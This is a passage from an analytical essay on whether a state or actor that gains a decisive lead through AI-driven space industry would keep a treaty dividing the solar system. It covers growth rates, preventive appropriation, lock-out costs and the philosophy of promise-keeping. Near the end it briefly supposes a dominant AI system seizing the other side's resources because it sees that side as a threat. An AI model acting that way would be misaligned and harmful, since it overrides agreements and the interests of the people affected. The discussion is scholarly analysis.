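| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

Davidson considers doubling times from a year down to weeks, and over that range a one-year lead could give the leader anything from a solid majority to practically everything. A six-month lead, roughly what the leading American laboratories now have over Chinese ones, would make the leader's industry 1.4 times the size of its rival's if industry doubled every year, and 64 times if it doubled every month. But a six-month lead in AI models does not guarantee a six-month lead in building factories on an asteroid.

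A late starter could try to catch up by spending more. In the forum essay, Stone estimates that after four years the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival would have to invest $40 billion to match it, or about $75 billion a year later. A large country could afford this, but Stone doubts that it could make and launch so many collectors in time.

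A late starter could also grow faster by copying what worked for the leader. If its doubling time were 10% shorter than the leader's, it would make up a one-year delay within ten years of the leader's start. On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, Mercury would still be almost whole by then. But a commenter on Stone's essay calculated that industry that doubled every month might use up Mercury in about four years. In that case, a late starter one year behind would need a doubling time 25% shorter than the leader's to catch up before the planet was gone.

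The same commenter agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive but did not expect one, because any power with the technology would know how much it would lose by waiting a year and would start at once. Stone answered that rivals might have nothing to spare because they were struggling to survive on Earth, or that a mining company might already have the equipment in place. A first mover might also pass off the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, though Stone gives this only about a 20% chance and doubts that the disguise could last.

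Davidson raised a different doubt in the comments. There may be room for so much growth on Earth that one country would become dominant before anyone built much in space. The race for the solar system would then have little effect on who became dominant, but the dominant country would still have to decide what to do with the other side's half.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

A lead in technology lasts only until rivals reach the same technological limits. In the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines that the United States has 90% of world output before that happens. If output per person later became equal everywhere, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would fall to about 4% of world output.

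Now suppose that the United States had claimed space resources in proportion to its strength while it was ahead. It would own 90% of the solar system. Even if the others matched every one of its inventions, they would have only a ninth of its resources between them. The United States could secure this advantage by taking no more than its share of output at the time, as long as it did so before the others caught up and kept what it took.

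Davidson is less sure that a country could increase its share by going into space. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if the others saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. It might get a larger share if the first to arrive had large advantages, or if it could persuade the others that it would never infringe on their sovereignty. But that promise would have the same commitment problem as the space treaty.

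Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable complicates the argument, because nearly all the material is taken in the last few years. A country that was far ahead in year 5 but had only 40% of the world's industry by year 30 might end up with close to 40% of the planet. To profit from its early lead, it would have to keep others away from places it was not yet using, which is harder to do peacefully.

The argument also gives a leader a reason to accept an equal division. Half of the solar system, held forever, is worth far more than 4% of the output of one planet. A leader that expected its advantage to fade might settle for half if trying for 90% carried a real danger of ending up with neither.

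### Acting now for fear of later

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears being weaker later. The political scientist Jack Levy treats prevention as a motive for war, not a type of war, and distinguishes it from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks it is about to be attacked. Dale Copeland argued in 2000 that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power fears a steep decline and attacks.

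The historical record only partly supports this motive. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) points out that, on a strict reading of power politics, a declining leader should always attack a rising challenger, yet such shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. According to the article, declining authoritarian leaders have preferred to attack, but no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, a year after Egypt arranged to buy large quantities of Soviet-bloc weapons, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 are possible exceptions.

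Dong Sun Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers over the past two centuries and argues that military strategy mainly explains which ones led to war. War is more likely when the declining state has a plan for quick victory by manoeuvre, because it then expects to win and fears that the opportunity will pass. A declining state that can only wear its enemy down is more inclined to settle. If the same holds for asteroids, a leader should be much more tempted to take them preventively when industry doubles in weeks than when the work takes a generation.

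Preventive appropriation is easier to justify than preventive war because it need not hurt anyone at first. The scruples that held the Americans back from bombing the Soviet Union in the 1940s were about killing millions of people in a surprise attack. A government that sent robots to an uninhabited asteroid could tell its citizens, and perhaps believe, that it was attacking nobody. Even if democracies do avoid preventive war, that may be little evidence that they would keep out of the other side's half of the asteroid belt.

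States have bought things simply to deny them to an enemy. During the Second World War, Germany needed tungsten for machine tools and armour-piercing shells. Its invasion of the Soviet Union cut the railway that brought tungsten from China, which left it dependent on mines in Spain and Portugal. Britain and the United States bought tungsten there that they did not need, to keep it from Germany. Their bidding raised the price many times over, which encouraged more mining, and Germany still got some. Germany's supply fell sharply only in 1944, after the Allies had cut off Spain's oil and pressed both governments to restrict exports.

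The tungsten case shows that governments will pay a lot to keep a resource from a rival, but the Allies were already at war with Germany. A leader in space would be acting against a rival that might never appear. It might also succeed more completely than the Allies did, because the supply of sunlight, unlike that of tungsten, doesn't grow when the price rises.

The "paper satellites" described in Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) are a peacetime comparison. These are applications for positions in geostationary orbit from governments or companies with no real intention of launching anything. An applicant can use the position to keep a competitor out, sell or lease it to someone who has a satellite, or hold it for a future national programme. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, applied for 16 positions and eventually settled for far fewer.

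Much of this hoarding is done for money rather than to shut out a rival. It is also limited, because the UN agency that coordinates the positions cancels a claim if no satellite appears within seven years. An operator that uses what it occupies is in a stronger position. By July 2026 SpaceX's Starlink had about 10,700 of the roughly 16,200 working satellites in low orbit. SpaceX sells internet access through them, so the numbers alone don't show whether it also wants to leave less room for others. A dominant actor could likewise explain any mine or collector as ordinary business.

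Suspicion can produce the same race even if neither side intends to exclude the other. The Otago Daily Times' *Race for the stars needs to have rules* reports that Bill Nelson, as head of NASA, worried publicly that China would land people at the Moon's south pole first and tell everyone else to "stay out". A Chinese official could say the same about the United States. Each government could then hurry to occupy the best sites only because it feared that the other would close them.

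### The price of locking others out

Everett Dolman argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that whoever controls the space around the Earth can dominate the Earth. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimated the cost of shutting rivals out in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), and they knew of no earlier estimate. They distinguish soft lock-out, which makes space more expensive for latecomers without force or threats, from hard lock-out, in which the first mover uses force to stop them from reaching space.

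For soft lock-out, Stone and colleagues looked for scarce resources without good substitutes. Some Earth orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground, and a first mover could crowd others out by filling them with data centres. It could also claim the best sites on the Moon. The researchers estimate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's cost of building a comparable presence in space, which they put at about $1 trillion.

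A premium of 5 to 7% is small compared with the advantage of starting early. If a rival's space industry doubled every year, a 7% premium would delay it by about five weeks. If it doubled every month, the delay would be three days. Stone and colleagues conclude that soft lock-out would help entrench an early lead but would not come close to keeping anyone out.

Hard lock-out depends on latecomers having to launch everything they want in space from Earth. One method would be a fleet of armed satellites that destroy rockets during launch. One estimate, based on existing launch and hardware costs, is that a first mover could set up a system to try to do this for about $150 billion to $390 billion. Over 20 years, the cost would be $600 billion to $1.6 trillion.

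The United States could afford it. The 20-year range works out to between $30 billion and $80 billion a year, at most about a quarter of one per cent of American output. The country is already pursuing a missile-defence system, Golden Dome. Stone and colleagues consider it similarly capable and cite an estimate that it would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. An American government could therefore acquire much of what it would need to lock others out without ever deciding to lock them out.

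The fleet might fail even if the leader could pay for it. Stone and colleagues sized it against today's fixed launch sites, and a rival that knew about the plan would change how it launched. The rival could also launch more rockets at once than the fleet could handle, attack the satellites, or threaten war on Earth. The leader would have to withstand all this until its own space industry had outgrown everyone else's. If that took 31 years, as in the Mercury plan, the fleet would cost $0.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion at the same annual rate. It would also have to stay effective while AI transformed both sides' weapons.

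A rival might react before the fleet was ready. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a report by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a Soviet anti-satellite weapon that American planners treated as operational before the Soviets did. China might likewise respond to an American system as if it worked, even if American engineers still had many problems to solve.

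A fleet that is never used could still be worth building as a bargaining chip, like the threatened fleets in the model by Davies and colleagues. The United States might build the means to lock rivals out, offer to give it up, and receive more than half of the solar system in exchange.

Overall, Stone and colleagues see about a 10% chance that the balance of power in space will simply reflect the balance on Earth. They see about an 85% chance that industry in space will grow fast enough to give the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still overcome. They give the remaining 5% to hard lock-out, which would give the first mover a decisive strategic advantage.

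The 85% covers a case in which the lead comes mostly from growth in space and lock-out adds only slightly to it, so it should not be read as a forecast that lock-out will work. The percentages are the researchers' own judgements about an industry that now makes up about 0.6% of the world economy, according to a figure cited by Stone and colleagues, and consists mostly of services such as communications and navigation. Still, they suggest that a leader who broke a space treaty in the hope of shutting rivals out for good would probably have to face those rivals again.

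This reassurance applies only to a leader that is not yet dominant. An actor that already had a decisive advantage on Earth could protect its satellites and ignore threats of war, so the main ways of breaking a lock-out would fail. Even the 10% case would give that actor control of space, since the balance there would reflect its dominance on Earth.

### Where the temptation is greatest

The RAND report argues that a state gains from moving first only if it ends up better off than it would have been by waiting. Being ahead of its adversary does not establish this, a point planners often miss. Whether the state gains depends on what the adversary would do in each case. The advantages of moving first have also tended not to last. The United States revealed its stealth aircraft in 1980, and Russia and China now have similar aircraft and ways to reduce the advantage.

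Whether a leader should take the other side's resources therefore depends on two dangers. If it waits, a rival may use those resources to catch up. If it acts, it may provoke retaliation. Suppose that being caught would cost the leader 10 units, retaliation would cost 20, and the taking itself costs 1. Suppose also that taking the resources removes the danger of being caught. With invented but plausible chances, the results are as follows:

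| Leader's position | Chance that a rival catches up if it waits | Chance of retaliation if it acts | Net value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | 60% | 50% | −5 |
| Large but temporary lead | 30% | 5% | +1 |
| Almost permanent lead | 1% | 0.1% | −0.92 |

A leader is most tempted to take space resources when its rivals can no longer do much to punish it but may be able to in a few decades. In a close race, the leader has the most to fear from its rival but cannot risk provoking it. If its position is almost permanent, it has little to prevent, even though it could act without being punished. This pattern requires the fear of immediate retaliation to fade sooner than the fear of eventual decline. It usually should, because a leader can judge its rivals' present strength better than their strength in thirty years.

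The pattern also depends on the cost of acting. If machines that copy themselves cut that cost from 1 unit to 0.05, the last row changes from a loss of 0.92 to a gain of 0.03. A secure leader can safely wait, but it might take the resources anyway because the cost is so low. Its motive would be so weak, though, that even a slight wish to keep its word would outweigh it.

A secure leader could also protect itself by supervising the weaker side. It could let the weaker side have its half of the asteroids but send inspectors to every factory there, or forbid particular weapons. That would break the spirit of an equal agreement, and perhaps its terms, but the weaker side would keep nearly all of the wealth. A leader that fears a future rival therefore has reason to take everything only if supervision is unreliable. It might be, since a very large solar collector can power a weapon as easily as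 a city.

Taking more territory could even add to the danger, since the leader's colonies in the other side's half might become the rivals it hoped to prevent. Leaving a region empty would avoid that problem, but the leader would then have to guard it.

### Could the weaker side defend its half?

A leader would have much less reason to take resources preventively if each side could easily defend what it had settled. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone expects attackers to have the advantage at first. New arrivals in a star system would have only a few years to build defences before the next ones came, and attackers would usually win battles between spacecraft. This stage might last about 20 years.

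Stone expects the advantage to shift to the defender once a civilisation has built a swarm around its star. Stone roughly guesses that a defender could hold off an all-out attack by an equal neighbour with a fifth of its own energy, and possibly with as little as a twentieth. A screen of debris could absorb the first strikes and give warning of others. The defender could also repair damage with nearby material, while the attacker would have to send everything across light-years and might wait a century to learn whether a strike had worked.

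Taken at face value, these ratios indicate how unequal a division could be before the stronger side could conquer the weaker. An attacker would need more than about 83% of the combined resources at five to one, and more than 95% at twenty to one. A country that had used a temporary lead to take 90% could therefore conquer the rest at five to one but not at twenty to one. Under an equal division, neither side could conquer the other at either ratio, so a leader could hand over the promised half without endangering its own.

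Strong defences would also make early arrival matter more. If nobody can dislodge the first settlers, a power that misses its chance to occupy an asteroid or star may never get another. A leader would then have less reason to fear the half its rival already held, and more reason to hurry into whatever was still empty. The best time to agree on a boundary would be before either side had sent many machines across it.

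Stone's ratios describe two stars light-years apart, and a divided solar system would be very different. Light takes only about 20 minutes to travel from Mercury's orbit to the asteroid belt, so an attacker would see its target almost as it is at that moment. Thin collectors kilometres wide could not easily dodge, and sturdier ones would need more material. McClintock and colleagues note that many military planners already think attack has the advantage in space near the Earth. A leader that shared this view might honour an equal division of distant stars, where its rival could do it little harm, but refuse to share the Sun.

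## If only its own values are left, would the winner keep its word?

The realist argument concludes that a dominant actor would keep only the agreements it wanted to keep. In one sense everyone does that, even a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection because he doesn't want his shop burned. Hobbes held that every voluntary act aims at the actor's own good (*Leviathan*, "Of Other Laws of Nature," Standard Ebooks). Anyone who accepts this can describe whatever the winner does as what it wanted, and the realist conclusion then predicts nothing.

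The English theologian Joseph Butler answered this view in 1726 by arguing that people's desires are always their own but need not be for their own benefit. A president who hands over half of the asteroids because she wants to keep a promise for its own sake is acting on her own desire, even though it leaves her with less.

The claim that the winner would keep its word only if it wanted to is empty unless "wanting" excludes fear of retaliation and the need for other people's goods, which both depend on what others can do. The realist claim is then that nothing the weaker side does or threatens would change the winner's conduct. This could be false, for instance if the weaker side's nuclear missiles survived. In a harsher version, "wanting" also excludes any wish to keep promises, so the winner would treat the asteroids exactly as if it had never signed an agreement. Goldsmith and Posner assume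 something close to this in their theory. But an actor that no longer fears others may still have a conscience, so dominance alone does not establish the harsher version.

Some philosophers have argued that even a winner without a conscience should keep its promises, because it would be irrational to break them.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes's Foole asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit them. His hardest case is a breach whose reward would let a man ignore even "the power of other men", which closely describes a decisive strategic advantage. One example is an heir who kills the king, his own father. Hobbes cites the jurist Edward Coke's rule that if the rightful heir stood condemned for treason, the crown would still pass to him and the condemnation would lapse at that moment. A dominant actor could similarly break the law and then rewrite it.

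Hobbes replied that an act that can be expected to destroy the person who does it is unreasonable, even if it happens to turn out well. He argued that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that allies will accept a known promise-breaker only by mistake. He added that seizing a throne also teaches others to do the same.

These are good reasons for a government still in the race to keep its word, since it needs suppliers and allies. They are much weaker once it has won, because it no longer needs allies and others could not copy its success. Hobbes's reply depends on people being roughly equal, and dominance ends that equality.

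Hobbes also limited the reply to certain promises. He thought mutual promises were not valid covenants without a power to enforce them, but he treated promises differently once one side had performed. Suppose China slowed its AI programme in return for a promise of half the asteroids, and the United States then won. China would already have done its part, so on Hobbes's view the United States would have reason to do its own. But the reason Hobbes gives for keeping such a promise is still the need for allies.

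### The driver in the desert

A later argument applies even if the promise-keeper will need no one afterwards. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a driver whose car breaks down in a desert. A stranger stops, and the driver offers a large reward for a lift, payable at the driver's home. The driver is purely self-interested and cannot lie convincingly. Both know that once the driver is home, paying will bring no further benefit, so the stranger leaves. The driver would have done better as someone who keeps promises.

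Both governments in the imagined space treaty are in the same position as the driver. Each wants the other's help in avoiding the worst outcome, and neither knows which of them will later have to give something up to keep the agreement.

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this kind of case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers. Straightforward maximisers do whatever benefits them most at each moment, so they break promises whenever that is to their advantage. Constrained maximisers keep mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to keep theirs, even when cheating would benefit them more. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the argument is that it is rational to acquire the second disposition because it brings the most benefit a person can practically get in dealings with others. Gauthier concluded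 that it is also rational to act on the disposition later.

The first step requires that others can tell the two sorts apart. Otherwise the best policy would be to look trustworthy and cheat. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, detect their intentions.

Moorhouse's figures show how well governments must detect insincerity for the argument to hold. At even odds, on the logarithmic measure, a government expects 2 with no deal and 3.70 with an equal split that both sides keep. It expects 3.85 if it plans to cheat after winning while its partner plans to keep the deal. If the partner signs only when it believes the government is sincere, sincerity is the better policy as long as it makes the government at least 9% more likely to get the deal, for example by giving it a 55% chance when a pretender would have 50%.

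This is a weak condition, but governments may still fail to meet it. The officials who sign may be sincere and then lose office, and nobody can know the intentions of successors who have not yet taken power. A government that values every unit equally has no reason to be sincere, because it gains nothing from a deal it means to keep. A deal it means to break is worth 7,500 units to it, compared with 5,000 for no deal.

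### Why acquiring a disposition does not settle whether to act on it

Gauthier's second step is more doubtful. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to become trustworthy but denies that this makes it rational to keep every promise. In one of his examples, two people who cannot deceive each other share a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the other hands over a coconut. The disposition to ignore threats was worth acquiring, but acting on it now would mean dying rather than giving up a coconut.

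Gauthier revised his view to deal with this example. Parfit considers a further revision, under which it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still beneficial. Because trustworthiness is useful in negotiating agreements, someone who always has another one to negotiate may need to stay trustworthy. But Parfit argues that in other cases it would be better to lose the disposition just long enough to break the promise. A dominant actor that needs no further agreements is an extreme case.

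I think Parfit's objection defeats the claim that reason alone would make the winner keep its word. But it doesn't settle what the winner would do, because a disposition can outlast its usefulness. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an online essay, proposes that people repeatedly faced situations like the driver's during human evolution, and that evolution favoured those who would pay even when they could no longer benefit from it. It proposes that they experience this disposition as a sense of duty. If so, a human winner might keep its word out of conscience.

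However, the mechanism in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* works on people whose neighbours can judge their character. A government or an AI system may never have passed through such a filter.

### What the other half would be worth

The more the winner would gain by breaking the agreement, the stronger its conscience would have to be to prevent it. In Moorhouse's example, breaking an equal split takes the winner from 5,000 units to 10,000. One way to measure the temptation is to ask how much risk of ending up with the loser's single unit the winner would accept for a chance at all 10,000.

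| How the winner values resources | Largest risk it would accept for the other half |
|---|---|
| Linear: each unit matters as much as the last | 50% |
| Logarithmic: each tenfold increase matters equally | 7.5% |
| Satiable: the first 10 units give half of all possible satisfaction | 0.1% |

The aversion to risk that makes the deal attractive beforehand also means the winner gains fairly little by breaking it afterwards, since the other half adds only 0.30 on the logarithmic measure. If the winner's values are linear, breaking the deal doubles the value it gets.

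But 0.30 is small only compared with losing nearly everything. On a logarithmic measure, every doubling is worth the same, so taking the other half would tempt the winner as much as doubling its income from $50,000 to $100,000 would tempt a household. Many people would break a promise for that if they were certain to get away with it. Only the satiable winner would find the other half almost worthless.

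In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks human values are quite satiable, because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. That preference rules out purely linear values, but a person with logarithmic values would share it.

Most people also want several things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that a very rich actor will satisfy its satiable wants first and spend most of the rest on whatever it values closest to linearly. Even a weak linear desire could then determine how it spends most of its resources.

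This weakens the reassuring argument about risk. Suppose the winner values its own consumption logarithmically, and each unit it spends on some cause adds 0.001 to its utility. It would spend about 434 units on itself and everything else on the cause. Before the race ends, it would sincerely prefer the equal split (worth 7.2 to it) to the gamble (worth 6.1). After winning, it would gain 5 by breaking the deal, more than 16 times as much as the purely logarithmic winner would.

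A smaller promise would be much easier to keep. If the treaty guaranteed the loser 1% of the total, or 100 units, a logarithmic winner would lose only 0.004 by honouring it, and a linear one would lose 1% of its payoff instead of half. If each were equally likely to win, two logarithmic governments would still get almost three-fifths of the benefit of an equal split.

Differences in values can also mean that the winner gives up little by sharing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. A linear winner would give up one galaxy in several billion far more readily than half of them.

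### Would reflection or power change the winner?

A winner with superintelligent advisers could spend the equivalent of millions of years thinking about what it ought to do. Some readers of early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a dictator would probably discover the right values this way and act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful. They compare moral views to people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

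Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people who learn them are not moved to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to agree. The winner may also not want to reflect at all. Politicians, for instance, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it.

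Extra wealth might not make the winner generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence, because billionaires still have rivals to outdo and may plan to give later. Linear desires also need not be kind, since someone might want ever more shrines to themselves or more galaxies than anyone else.

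Generosity and promise-keeping can also conflict. A winner that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might break the treaty because it thought the other side would waste its half, while a selfish but satiable winner might keep it out of indifference. The weaker side needs a winner that respects agreements even when it believes it could use the resources better.

Moral uncertainty might give the winner a reason to leave the other side its share, whether or not it had promised to. In the Forethought essay on early agreements, Moorhouse argues that someone unsure which values are right should probably prefer a future with several value systems to staking everything on one. But reflection could also give the winner an excuse to break its word. Moorhouse suggests that agreements might let a later AI model cancel terms that one side had badly misjudged. A winner that controlled that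 model could decide it had misjudged the whole treaty and cancel it.

Victory may also change the people who win. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported experiments in which leaders decided how to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, or with more options to choose from, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but power affected them too. But in 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues had found that feeling powerful went with more selfishness only in people who did not see being moral as central to their identity. In people who did, it went with less.

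These experiments involved small sums and ordinary participants, so they are weak evidence of how the ruler of a solar system would behave. People who win a race for dominance may also have already wanted power more than most. The weaker side should therefore not assume that the leader it negotiated with will keep the same priorities after winning, even if that leader stays in office.

If the winner is an AI system, its developers may have some influence over its values in advance. Bostrom suggests that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence goals that are easily satisfied than to align it fully with what humans want. Such a system would have little use for the other half of the asteroids, but it might still take them if it saw the other side as a threat.

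### Reasons from beyond the Earth

Under two proposals, even an actor that dominated Earth would have something outside itself to consider. Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere, the operators of a simulation that humans live in, or a god. If these beings share norms, a new superintelligence would have reason to respect those norms, which might favour those who cooperate with weaker parties.

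Some of these reasons are prudential. If the host could punish or reward the winner, it would be an ordinary outside restraint, and the winner would be dominant only locally. Even a small chance of such a host could matter to some winners. By the figures in the table, a satiable winner would leave the other half alone if breaking the treaty raised its chance of ruin by more than about 0.1 percentage points, while a linear one would accept almost any risk below 50%. Bostrom's other reasons are moral. He accepts that a superintelligence might follow them only if it already had moral motives, so they are part of the winner's values.

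*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that the proposal rests on several assumptions. Distant civilisations would have to be rational, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far away. Their preferences would have to give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. Deference is of little practical use to an actor that does not know the norms. The host might, for example, favour whoever uses the asteroids most efficiently.

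The other proposal requires no contact or punishment. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game in which 20 people each choose, without communicating, between taking $5 for themselves and giving $2 to each of the other 19. Each receives $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Taking pays $5 more than giving, whatever the others do. But if the players know that they reason very similarly, a player who gives has evidence that the others will give too.

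Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it contains many similar reasoners with different values. A winner that gives up a little to help other value systems gains evidence that distant winners are doing the same for its own values. The party it helps need not be able to help it in return, which makes the idea unusually relevant to a loser with nothing to offer.

Many decision theorists reject the first step, because the winner's choice cannot cause anything in places it can never reach. Those who accept it still have to estimate how closely such choices are linked. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, give an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share one's values. By those values, cooperating is worth about $30 and refusing about $21. This assumes that one's choice is linked half as strongly to the choices of agents with different values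 as to those of agents with the same values. If the link were only a third as strong, refusing would be slightly better. Nguyen and Aldred call the size of this ratio highly contested. The Center on Long-Term Risk published Oesterheld's paper, but its *Overview* says that the topic is not currently one of its research priorities.

Oesterheld also thinks the idea has few implications for how agents on Earth treat one another, since they usually have better evidence about each other's behaviour. It might lead a winner to promote values common across the universe without giving the loser its promised half. Distant cooperation could give a winner with no sympathy for the loser a reason to be generous, but only if the winner already cared what happens in places it will never see and accepted the disputed reasoning.
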